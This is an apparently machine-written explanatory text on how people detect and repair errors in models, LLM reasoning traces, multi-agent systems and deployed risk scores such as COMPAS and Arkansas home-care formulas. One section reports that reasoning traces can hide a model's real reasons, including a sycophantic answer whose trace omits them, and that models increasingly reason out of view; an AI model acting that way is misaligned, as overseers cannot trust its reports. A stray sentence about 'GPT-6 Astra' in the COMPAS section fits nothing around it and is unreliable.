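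The readable rules had exposed a defect in the data that affected every model trained on it, including the project's most accurate model, a black-box neural network. The team assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, and they knew ways to correct it. They rejected the network anyway because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women had also received especially intensive treatment, the network might have recommended sending them home.

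Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with an additive model. It calculates

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ),

where *p* is the probability of death and *β*₀ is a starting value. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features, such as age and cancer. There were 46 curves and 10 pairs. The model was slightly more accurate than the black boxes it was compared with, but the 1990s neural network was not among them.

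To read a curve, a doctor finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and reads the points off the vertical axis. Positive points raise the risk and negative points lower it. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. Suppose the starting value is −2.197, which corresponds to a risk of 10%, and everything else about the patient is average. At 86 the total is −1.847, a risk of 13.6%, and at 40 it is −2.467, a risk of 7.8%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise the risk from 10% to at least 23%.

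The model gave asthma negative points, so having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. A doctor could see that this was wrong because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A list that only ranked asthma among the important features would have looked sensible, because it would not have shown the direction of the effect.

Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to repair the model by hand. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Suppose asthma subtracts 0.3 from the log-odds, lowering a patient's predicted risk from 10% to 7.6%. Deleting the term restores the 10%, and changing it to +0.3 gives 13%. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so removing one doesn't systematically raise or lower the predictions.

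Choosing a new value for the asthma term is harder than seeing that the old one is wrong. The records don't show what would have happened to asthma patients without intensive care, so the expert has to supply the number. Testing the repaired model on other patients from the same hospitals wouldn't show whether that number is right. The model might look less accurate than before, because asthma patients in those hospitals did die less often. Deleting the asthma term might not remove the whole problem, because other features in the model, such as wheezing, could carry some of the same information.

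### How far the pneumonia case goes

By 2015 the asthma fault had been known for about two decades, so finding it again mostly confirmed a suspicion. Better evidence of discovery is that the curves also showed an apparently lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care, but left this for further investigation.

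An odd curve for heart rate led the researchers to discover that the records contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as 0. They couldn't explain why risk jumped at ages 67 and 86. The jumps may have been due to retirement, to doctors treating very old patients differently, or to a quirk in the model.

The pneumonia case is good evidence that specialists can find unexpected faults by reading a model. It doesn't show how often they do, since nobody knows how many faults the team missed. There was also no second team using an explained black box for comparison. Kaur's data scientists used the same kind of curves, and only a few questioned the spike at 38. They may have lacked the subject knowledge that made the asthma curve look wrong, or the time to investigate.

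Reading every curve also becomes impractical as models grow. Caruana and colleagues built another additive model, with 4,456 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. A doctor who spent a minute on each term would need 74 hours. They instead showed the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. Such a list can help a doctor understand why a patient's risk is high, but it would not include a fault like the one with asthma, which lowers the predicted risk.

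## Experiments on checking language-model reasoning and agents

Many language models write a *reasoning trace*, which is text that comes before the final answer. Because a trace is ordinary prose, people can check it without learning to read a chart or a formula. In experiments with short traces, people have found most of the false statements that researchers inserted, but they often fail to notice when a step is missing. Trials with longer traces, and with agents that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser, have been small. In one of them, people could describe what had gone wrong but rarely fixed it.

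### Readable reasons that may not be the real ones

The loan applicant's printed sum is the lender's actual calculation, so changing 10 late payments to 1 must lower the total. A reasoning trace has no such fixed connection to the answer. The model generates its answer from both the question and the trace, so the trace can influence the answer, but so can any detail in the question. Suppose a student asks whether a proof is correct and mentions that her professor thinks it is. The model might agree because of that remark and write five steps of algebra that never mention the professor. Even if every step were true, the trace would leave out the reason for the answer.

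Research since 2023 has found that reasoning traces can misrepresent what determined a model's answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) therefore does not treat traces as faithful records of a model's computation. Some reasoning may not appear in a trace at all. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

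As Fok and Weld argued about explanations in general, faithfulness matters less for checking a single answer than for repairing a system. Correcting a step that the model didn't rely on may change nothing. Experiments with reasoning traces have mostly tested whether people can find a flaw in the written argument.

A written argument can also persuade people who don't check it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people received difficult factual questions along with a language model's answers, some right and some wrong. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, much as in the experiments with simpler models. Links to sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but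 only 3 of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contained a contradiction.

### Contradictions, omissions and tone

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which flaws people notice in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning for that verdict. The researchers took sound reasoning traces and introduced one of three flaws into most of them. A contradiction made one step conflict with another, a hallucination added a detail that was not in the picture or the description, and an omission removed something the argument needed. The workers said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

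| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

These figures overstate how many people found the flaw, because people also reported errors in sound reasoning 15.5% of the time. If those who missed a flaw reported one at the same rate, about 63% actually noticed the contradictions and 28% noticed the omissions.

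Readers can spot a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but to spot an omission they have to work out what the argument needs. Some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to mention, so inattention may not explain every missed omission. But omissions were the most common flaw when the team used GPT-5.2 to judge the ordinary reasoning of six models.

Other models have the same weakness when used as checkers. When Park and colleagues asked the six models to find the inserted flaws, the models caught 30% to 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. In a test of three wordings of the request, asking specifically about omissions raised detection to 90%, but the checker then also flagged half of the sound traces as flawed.

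The team also varied the tone by adding words such as "possibly" or "definitely". People reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged traces, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages appear to include traces without errors, so a confident tone may also have prevented some false alarms. However, its effect was strongest for omissions, which people were already most likely to miss.

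People who missed a flaw in the reasoning gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, almost as high as the rating from people who had read sound reasoning. Those who reported an error in flawed reasoning gave it an average of 1.99. The study can't show whether people overlooked flaws because they agreed with the verdict or agreed with it because they saw nothing wrong.

### Comparing ways to show the reasoning

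Arithmetic is easier to check than a moral judgement because the reader can redo each step. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of displaying solutions to school arithmetic problems, such as finding the area of a tiled bathroom. One was plain text. The other three were interactive, put the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution, and gave each quantity its own colour. One of these showed the steps as text, one at a time, another showed them in a format resembling computer code, and the third showed them as a graph in which lines connect each quantity to the ones calculated from it.

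Each of 125 students used one display to judge ten solutions of four to seven steps. Nine solutions each contained an inserted error of a different type. Students who thought a solution was wrong had to name the faulty step.

| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
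| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays did significantly better than plain text, but they did not differ significantly from one another. The benefit may come from the summary and colours they shared rather than from the graph. The differences in time could easily be due to chance, and the displays did not differ significantly on any single type of error.

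Since nine out of ten solutions were wrong, a student who rejected all of them without reading would have scored 90%, which is more than any group averaged. How often students found the step with the error is a better measure, because rejecting everything wouldn't raise it. The study can't show much about false alarms, since each student saw only one correct solution. The published statistics also seem to contain a copying error, because the overall test result is identical for accuracy, identifying the step and time, even though the results for individual pairs of displays differ between measures.

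Lim and colleagues compared different ways of reasoning instead of different displays of the same solution. They had GPT-5 answer arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and questions about documents in six formats, and kept the 27 of 140 problems that it got right in all six. They inserted a wrong calculation or a false premise into some of the reasoning traces. In the error-finding part of the study, each of the 50 participants saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without.

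| Format | Reported or suspected the error | Identified the wrong step | False alarms on correct traces | Participants who found it most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Simple steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
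| Series of smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| General template, then solution | 26 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

People nearly always suspected an error when there was one, whatever the format. But they found the step with the error in 21 of 24 cases with simple steps and only 12 of 24 with a plan, possibly because a plan and the solution that follows it repeat the same content, which gives the reader more places to look. Simple steps also led to the fewest false alarms, but the study was too small to show whether the difference between 2 of 26 and 5 of 26 was real.

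The high rates of suspicion probably reflect the study's design. A participant who saw the same problem six times could notice that two versions disagreed and infer that one was wrong, whereas an ordinary user sees only one trace. Participants who found the faulty step also often misidentified the error. They chose the right type in only 43 of 109 cases, and someone who mistakes a false premise for an arithmetic slip will make the wrong correction.

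Lim and colleagues stress that people preferred plans and smaller questions even though they checked simple steps better. But the preference was slight, with 13 votes for plans and 11 each for smaller questions and simple steps. Participants overrated plans, but they judged simple steps fairly accurately, choosing them most often as the format that made errors easiest to detect.

### Whether the two studies conflict

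Plain step-by-step text did worst in Zhou and colleagues' study and best in Lim and colleagues', but the two studies compared it with different alternatives. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how it was displayed, while Lim and colleagues changed the reasoning itself and did not test a graph or any of the interactive displays. The results are compatible if a simple sequence of steps is easy to check and a good display makes it easier still. One of the displays that beat plain text was step-by-step text with a summary and colours added.

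The detection rates of the two studies aren't comparable either. The arithmetic study used nine types of error, including missing steps, and its students saw each problem once. The study of six formats left out missing steps, which people found hardest to notice in the moral judgements, and it let people compare versions. Neither study showed simple steps and plans each in a plain and an interactive display, so neither separates the effect of the reasoning from the effect of its appearance.

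### Long traces with real errors

The inserted errors in these experiments were probably easier to find than real ones. Each flawed solution usually contained only one error in a handful of steps, and participants were told to look for it. A real trace can have more than a hundred steps, and the model may go back, correct itself or abandon a line of reasoning.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a program designed to help people find errors in such traces. It splits a trace into sentences and uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each one depends on. It checks factual claims by searching the web. To check an inference, it uses a language model to translate the sentences into formal logic, and a separate program then tests whether the conclusion follows. The user sees a diagram that marks suspected errors in red and connects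 them to the later steps they affect.

The researchers tested the checker on 13 traces in which people had labelled the errors sentence by sentence. On average, it found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. At those rates, a trace with 10 errors would get about 26 flags, 18 of them false. A simpler method that asked GPT-5 about each sentence found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were right. The team chose to accept more false alarms because a user can dismiss a false flag by reading the evidence but may have to search the whole trace to find a missed error.

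One participant, a mathematics student, used ReasonDiag on a 97-step trace that ended in a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. She followed the red lines back from the answer and found the cause. The problem required borrowing one from the thousands, but the model had never reduced the thousands digit.

Another participant examined a model's answer to a question about how many times the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 came to bat that season. The model had first given some statistics with the words "but I'm not sure", and later repeated them as fact, so someone who read only the end of the trace would have seen no sign of doubt. The model had also gathered facts about one player, Roy White, and then dropped him without making the comparison it needed. The diagram showed this omission as a branch that stopped short.

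These cases show how a diagram can help, but not how often. The 16 participants rated ReasonDiag 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps, but the team did not measure how many errors the participants found or compare them with people who read the plain text. Several participants also wanted help correcting errors, complaining that the program "only marks it but does not resolve it".

### Rewinding a team of agents

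In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) describe AGDebugger, a tool they designed for correcting teams of agents that send one another messages. In the team they studied, an orchestrator agent planned the work and instructed four others, which browsed the web, read files, wrote code and ran it. The team got the same question about the Yankees wrong after exchanging 71 messages, which produced a log of about 6,400 words.

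AGDebugger saves the state of every agent before each message. A user who finds a bad instruction can go back to that point, rewrite the message and rerun the agents from there. The program restores the saved states and starts a new branch of the conversation, which it displays beside the old one. Like EluciDebug's unlimited undo, this lets people experiment without losing earlier work. They also don't have to restart the whole task to test one change.

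Rewinding has limits. For the agent that browses the web, AGDebugger saves the page's address and the position on the page, but not everything that was running there. Rewinding also can't reverse an agent's actions in the outside world, such as sending an email to a customer.

In the first part of the trial, six people with experience of language models looked for errors in two failed runs. Each used AGDebugger for one run and, for the other, a version that showed the log but did not allow edits. They described the errors equally well with both. With AGDebugger, they spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before changing anything. Five of the six preferred it, mainly because they could edit messages.

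In the second part, eight other people had 30 minutes to lead the agents to the right answer. They made 24 edits, 14 of which made an instruction more specific. For example, one participant changed a request to find the player with the most walks into an instruction to sort the batting table by walks and use the first row. Five edits simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan, such as by suggesting that the agents look for a code library with old baseball statistics.

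Only two of the eight people got the right answer, although they all started with a list of the errors that the first group had found. So knowing the errors was not enough to work out which change would work. Some asked the browsing agent to visit three websites at once, which seems reasonable, but the agent could do only one thing per instruction. Being able to read every message did not mean they knew how the agent would act on it.

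Both successful participants had edited an early message. Later edits may have less effect because the agents also process all the earlier messages, which still reflect the old plan. But the trial had only eight participants and no comparison group, so it can't show that early edits work better or that AGDebugger helps people correct more errors than another tool would.

It can also be hard to tell whether an edit worked, because language models may respond differently to the same input. Suppose a team of agents gets a task right one time in five without help. A user who makes five useless edits and reruns the task after each has a 67% chance of seeing at least one success. Luck is less likely to explain the two successes in this trial, since the team had consistently failed these tasks before. In ordinary use, the user would have to run both the original and the edited message several times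 to tell whether the edit helped.

Editing a message repairs only one run, so the orchestrator may write the same vague instruction the next time someone asks a similar question. AGDebugger also lets users change the agents' standing instructions, which would apply to later messages, but none of the participants did so. They seemed to worry about breaking agents they didn't fully understand.

### Stepping in while the system works

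A user can also intervene before the system has finished. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a program that turns a model's reasoning trace into a tree of topics. Someone who asks where to go for spring break can delete the branch about beaches or add one about cost, and the model then bases its answer on the edited tree. An early version stopped at every topic for approval, but users soon lost patience, so Hippo now stops only when it needs clarification.

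In a 16-person trial, participants felt more in control and more aware of the model's assumptions with Hippo than with a simpler display that also allowed edits. But these ratings did not measure whether participants corrected more errors, and Hippo is for decisions with uncertain trade-offs, where there may be no right answer.

A trial of the program MUSE (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured success more directly. Fifteen people used an agent for data-science tasks such as predicting food delivery times, with up to 30 minutes for each of two tasks. One group of five saw the agent's raw logs. Another had a display based on an earlier tool, DiLLS, with layered summaries and warnings about suspicious steps. The third used MUSE, which has summaries and the same kind of warnings but also suggests repairs that the user can apply on the spot. A user might be warned, for example, that the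 agent had deleted every row with a missing value, including early sales records that were still useful.

| Result | Raw logs | DiLLS | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average minutes per task | 26 | 19 | 17 |
| Warnings fixed per person | no warnings | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Average confidence in the result | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

Success rates differed between the groups only among people who did not consider themselves experts on agents. Self-described experts succeeded at all their tasks in every group. The others succeeded at one task out of six with raw logs, and at five out of six with each of the other two displays. This suggests that non-experts need more than access to everything the agent did. But both of the more successful displays had summaries and warnings, so the trial can't show whether the summaries or the warnings helped. There were also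 only three non-experts per group, so chance may explain much of the difference.

People fixed more than three times as many warnings with MUSE as with DiLLS, but didn't complete more tasks successfully. The researchers counted a task as successful if the agent's method was sound, so further repairs may have brought improvements that this standard didn't capture. Some of the warnings may also have been unimportant or wrong. People with raw logs were more confident than people with DiLLS, even though they failed half their tasks and people with DiLLS failed only one.

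Participants were more likely to act on a warning when the remedy was clear. They requested seven revisions in response to warnings about how the agent had tested its model, such as relying on a single split of the data. They requested only two in response to warnings about what the data meant, although unchecked assumptions about the data's structure accounted for 56% of all warnings. To correct such an assumption, a user has to know what the columns contain.

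## Records of errors found and missed in deployed systems

In an experiment, researchers know which outputs are wrong, and missing one harms nobody. When a parole board or benefits office relies on a wrong score, someone may stay in prison or lose help with washing and dressing. Records from such systems suggest that people can reject wrong scores without seeing how the system works, if they have other information and the authority to use it. Some people in these records found an error but could not get anyone to correct it.

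### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. The staff who take the calls decide which reports the county will investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scored risk from 1 to 20. One of its models predicted whether the authorities would place a child outside the home, and the other predicted whether someone would report the child again. Staff saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the case, without the inputs or an explanation.

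If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the program labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", meaning the county should investigate. Staff could still decide not to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. When the program looked up a family's history, the database sometimes returned zeros for information that was in the county's records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with the decisions staff made. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

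| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases with the mandatory label | 66% |
| Cases that had the label only because of a wrong score | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 on the screen, but the right score was higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 on the screen, and the right score was the same or lower | about 30% |

Staff paid attention to the program. Among cases whose correct score called for the label, they investigated 58% before the program was introduced and 71% afterwards. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. If a case should have had the label, they were about equally likely to investigate whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at discounting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. This difference may arise because a caller's account can give a strong reason to investigate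 but can seldom prove that a child is safe.

The 57% is not the share of wrong scores that misled the staff, because some of those cases had a correct score just below 18, and staff could have had good reasons to investigate that were unrelated to the score. The "correct" score is also only what the models would have produced from correct inputs, and the models may have been wrong about the family. Some evidence suggests that the staff's own judgement was good. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county provided services in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. These figures can't show what happened in families that nobody visited.

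The staff had information that the program lacked. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records and find the history that the program had read as zero. They had also made these decisions for years without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. This fits the experiments on single predictions, where people mainly needed their own idea of the right answer.

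However, the staff only corrected the program's outputs, one case at a time, and there is no sign that they traced the wrong scores to the faulty database queries. If the screen had shown the inputs, someone who had just read about a family's earlier investigations might have noticed that the program counted none. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this possible, but they also think that staff might have trusted the neat display, stopped looking at the original records, and so missed more children at risk. The flat with three bathrooms makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. The county never tried the program with explanations, so we can't tell from its records which would have happened.

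People in other settings may catch different errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that sometimes contained human mistakes. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to go along with ones that were too low for violent offences. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff were best at handling scores that were too low.

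### One question on a prison form

Staff at the hotline could overrule a wrong score, but a prisoner has to persuade someone else to do it. Rebecca Wexler, then a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, described one such case in Washington Monthly in 2017. It concerns COMPAS, the secret formula that Rudin uses as her main example.

Glenn Rodríguez had been in prison for 26 years for taking part, at 16, in an armed robbery that left a man dead. He had taken college classes, trained service dogs for wounded veterans and gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction. In July 2016 the parole board refused to release him, partly because of his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct".

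Rodríguez noticed the error because he could see the answers on his form and knew his own record. Question 19 asks the evaluator whether the prisoner appears to have "notable disciplinary issues", and the evaluator had ticked "yes". The form covers the official disciplinary record separately, so this question adds the evaluator's opinion.

He then had to find out whether the answer mattered. Because the weights are secret, he couldn't calculate what his score would have been with a "no". But he had been in prison long enough to know men with similar backgrounds, and they let him see their results. One man's answers matched his except on question 19, which made him suspect that this answer was "changing everything". Then the prison reassessed another man and changed only that answer, from "yes" to "no", and the man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

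GPT-6 Astra probed the simulated patient networks in much the same way, but Rodríguez could not run COMPAS himself, so he had to find prisoners whose forms happened to differ in the right way. The second comparison is stronger because it involves the same man before and after the change, but it doesn't prove that Rodríguez's own score would have fallen by seven points. Even if the formula is a weighted sum, so that changing the answer to question 19 changes everyone's total by the same amount, that change could move two people by different numbers of points on a ten-point scale.

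Rodríguez's third step was to ask for a correction in a written complaint. In September 2016 the prison's rehabilitation coordinator agreed, writing that the answer "should be changed" and that the original assessment should not go to the board. No new assessment followed. Rodríguez wrote to lawyers, including Wexler, and filed a formal grievance. In January 2017 he faced the board again with the same score.

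The board released him anyway. He told the commissioners that the score did not represent who he was, and one of them pointed out that he was still young enough to rebuild his life. According to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), he left prison in mid-May, and he could neither explain the effect of the error nor persuade anyone to correct it. But the coordinator's letter, which Wexler quotes, suggests that he did persuade one person. In both accounts, the score stayed the same.

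Nobody can say whether the error delayed his release. Without the high score, the board might have released him six months earlier, or it might have refused him for some other reason. It later released him with the same score, so the score was not the only factor in its decisions.

An answer to Question 19 is also harder to correct than the mistyped late payments in the loan example, which a bank statement could disprove, because no document can prove that a man doesn't "appear" to have notable issues. Rodríguez noticed that some prisoners who had been violent within the past two years had a "no" on their forms and a low score. A published formula would have shown how much the score depended on one evaluator's opinion, which a prison service might want to know before it buys the product, though it would not have settled who deserved which answer.

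### The home-care formula in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers who help elderly and disabled people at home with tasks such as dressing, bathing and cooking. Assessors used to interview each person and decide how often a carer should visit. In *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, Lecher (2018) describes one person who got help this way, Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and can't get out of bed alone. In 2016 the state replaced the assessors' judgement with a formula that used the results of a computerised assessment.

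One of the lawyers who challenged the formula on behalf of people who lost care writes in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts. The lawyer also reports that people with conditions such as quadriplegia and multiple sclerosis lost between 20% and 50% of their care hours, and that some developed bed sores because nobody came to turn them.

A large cut in care hours may result from an error or from a state's decision to spend less, which the formula carries out as intended. Someone whose care falls from 40 hours a week to 24 knows that she can't manage, but she can't tell from the number whether the cause is a wrong entry, a bad formula or a smaller budget. She is in the same position as the loan applicant whose letter contains only the words "high risk", except that she may have no alternative to the state's program.

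Two people on the programme, Ethel Jacobs and Bradley Ledgerwood, sued in federal court in May 2016. They argued that the assessment had led to arbitrary cuts, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. The court record in Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* shows that Jacobs won on notice, the information the state has to give people about a decision so that they can contest it, and that the court issued a permanent injunction. It also shows that she lost on a separate claim that the programme lacked ascertainable standards, which roughly means rules that people can find out.

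In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, found that the state had not given the public adequate notice before introducing the formula, and ordered the state to stop using it until it announced proper rules (Associated Press, 2018).

Both courts ruled against the state because it had not given proper notice when it introduced the formula and told people about their cuts. Neither ruling depended on showing that the formula had given a particular person the wrong number of hours. The lack of notice was enough to stop the formula, and may have been easier to prove than a mistake in the calculation. But a state that loses on these grounds can use the same formula again once it gives proper notice.

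The challenge also took more legal work and money than most people could manage alone. According to the Justia docket, the federal court awarded fees for 378.9 hours of legal work, more than nine full-time weeks, plus about $8,000 for taking sworn statements. Jacobs had died by then, and the court made the award on behalf of her estate.

Three other disabled people in Arkansas later sued state officials over their right to a fair procedure in the programme, and settled for $460,000 in compensation and legal costs. The settlement, described in Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023), also requires the state to improve the programme for all of its roughly 11,000 members. In May 2026, a man with developmental disabilities sued Nebraska over its new assessment system. Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed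 by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* (2026) describes the system as an algorithm that cuts many people's home care.

### What secrecy, complexity and procedure each contributed

Secrecy delayed Rodríguez and nearly stopped him, but the lack of a procedure for correcting a wrong input did more harm. If he had known the weights, he could have worked out the effect of question 19 in minutes. Without them, as Wexler points out, officials have little reason to spend time on a wrong answer that might not affect the score. Rodríguez overcame the secrecy, but his score still did not change. If the prison had been required to rerun the assessment within a month of acknowledging a mistake, he would have had a new score before his hearing without learning any of the weights.

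Complexity explains very little in his case, since the obstacle was a single answer and the comparison between 8 and 1 was easy to understand. The Allegheny County program did combine many facts about each family, which was why the county wanted a score, but staff resisted the wrong scores without needing to follow the calculation. The two Arkansas rulings do not address whether the people affected could have understood the formula if they had seen it.

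Secrecy matters much more when someone suspects an error in the formula than when they suspect one in the data entered into it. Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison after COMPAS rated him a high risk, argued that the score counted his sex against him. He had no wrong entry to point to. The company would not reveal how it weighed sex, and the state's supreme court did not make it do so. Even a better complaints procedure could not have shown whether he was right.

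Wexler describes two cases in which disclosure revealed a problem. In January 2016 PredPol, a company that predicts where crimes will happen, published a general description of its method. An outside group, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, rebuilt the program from the description and ran it on police records. Even when crimes were spread evenly across a city, the program sent police to areas that already appeared often in police records. More police there would then record more crimes, which would seem to confirm the prediction. In the other case, New York City's medical examiner had refused for years to release the code of a DNA analysis program. A federal judge ordered the city to show it to one defendant, and his experts soon found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors.

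Specialists found the problem in both cases. Neither case suggests that a defendant could have found it by reading the code, and in the first the fault was in the police data, which a description of the method does not contain. Wexler chose these examples to argue for disclosure, and a case in which experts read the code and found nothing would not have helped that argument.

The two case reports differ from Allegheny County in who had the power to act. Allegheny's hotline staff could set aside a wrong score the same afternoon, or ask a supervisor to approve doing so. Rodríguez's coordinator accepted that his form was wrong, but nothing happened. Arkansas had replaced the people whose judgement might have served as a check. These cases don't establish that authority matters more than understanding, because the hotline staff also knew far more about their cases than a parole board learns in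 one hearing. But understanding the error could not correct Rodríguez's score unless the people able to rerun it did so.

### Disputing a credit report

American consumers have the kind of procedure that Rodríguez lacked, but for their credit reports. They can dispute an item, and the credit reporting agency then generally has 30 days to investigate. It must check with the lender or other firm that supplied the item, and delete anything it finds inaccurate or can't verify. The formulas that turn reports into credit scores remain secret.

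The Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012) describes a study in which 1,001 people each reviewed their credit reports from the three national agencies with a trained helper. The helper encouraged them to dispute any mistake that might affect their credit score, and 262 people (26%) did so.

| What the agencies did | People | Share of those who disputed |
|---|---|---|
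| Made changes that dealt with every dispute | 97 | 37% |
| Made some changes but left other disputed items as they were | 109 | 42% |
| Changed nothing | 56 | 21% |

About four in five of the people who complained, 206 in all, got at least one change to their credit reports without knowing the scoring formula. Scores also changed for 129 of them, though for over half of these the largest change was less than 20 points. For 52 people, about 5% of all participants, the score rose enough to put them in a lower risk group for car loans, which could mean a cheaper loan. Scores changed on 211 reports and fell on 16 of them.

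This is good evidence that people can find and correct wrong inputs when they can see them and the record-keeper has to respond. It also supports the suspicion that much of the benefit of the loan applicant's printed sum comes from the entries, since these consumers saw only the entries. But the helper told them which kinds of item count towards a score, which is part of what they would have learned from a readable formula. Without that help, someone might have spent her effort on a misspelt address, which doesn't affect the score. The study also had no group that could see the formula, so we can't tell from it how much more such a group would have corrected.

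The error figures are uncertain because the outcome of a dispute does not prove whether an item was wrong. A credit reporting agency deletes an account if the lender fails to confirm it, even if the account was accurate, and it may leave a real error in place because the lender repeated the mistake. The Federal Trade Commission therefore gives a range of 10% to 21% for the share of consumers with a confirmed error that could affect their score. If every complaint had been justified, the score would have changed on 363 reports instead of 211.

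Only 3.9% of the people invited took part, so the participants may not have been typical, though they resembled the others in most respects the researchers could check. They also mostly disputed items that counted against them. Someone whose report leaves out a missed payment has no reason to complain, so the study provides little evidence about errors in consumers' favour.

Outside the study, people have no helper, and many never open their reports. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, had argued in 2009 that agencies handle disputes so automatically that consumers can't effectively challenge some errors. The study did not examine that claim. Even with help, participants often got only part of what they asked for, and more than half of those who won a change still had something on their report that they believed was false.

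### The right to an explanation in European law

European law gives people the right to know how a firm used their data, as well as the right to see the data. The history in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) shows how long it can take to enforce that right. After a mobile operator refused a customer a €10 contract, she complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm that had assessed her credit to explain how it had used her data. The firm challenged the order in court on grounds of trade secrecy. It lost in October 2019, and the judgment became final.

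The firm told her nothing more after losing, so she still had no explanation. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, nevertheless decided that the firm had already told her enough. She sued again, and in 2022 the new court referred questions to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, more than five years after she had won, when the courts were still working out what the firm had to tell her.

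The firm's explanation to her also seemed to be false. It said it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit. Yet the operator had refused her because the firm had assessed her as not creditworthy. In the terminology of black-box explanation, the firm's account appeared to lack soundness. She could tell that something was wrong only because she knew about the refusal, and she would have had no way to detect a false account that was consistent with it.

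An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that the firm remedy this by giving her the data it used, the formula, the value it assigned to each fact about her, and the ranges within which people get the same value. The expert also proposed that the firm supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the firm really used that rule.

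The Court of Justice of the European Union chose a different balance, requiring the firm to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" and to explain any difference between the score it sent her and the one it gave the operator. But she gets this only in a short form she can understand, and the court or regulator that sees the firm's trade secrets may have to do the full check.

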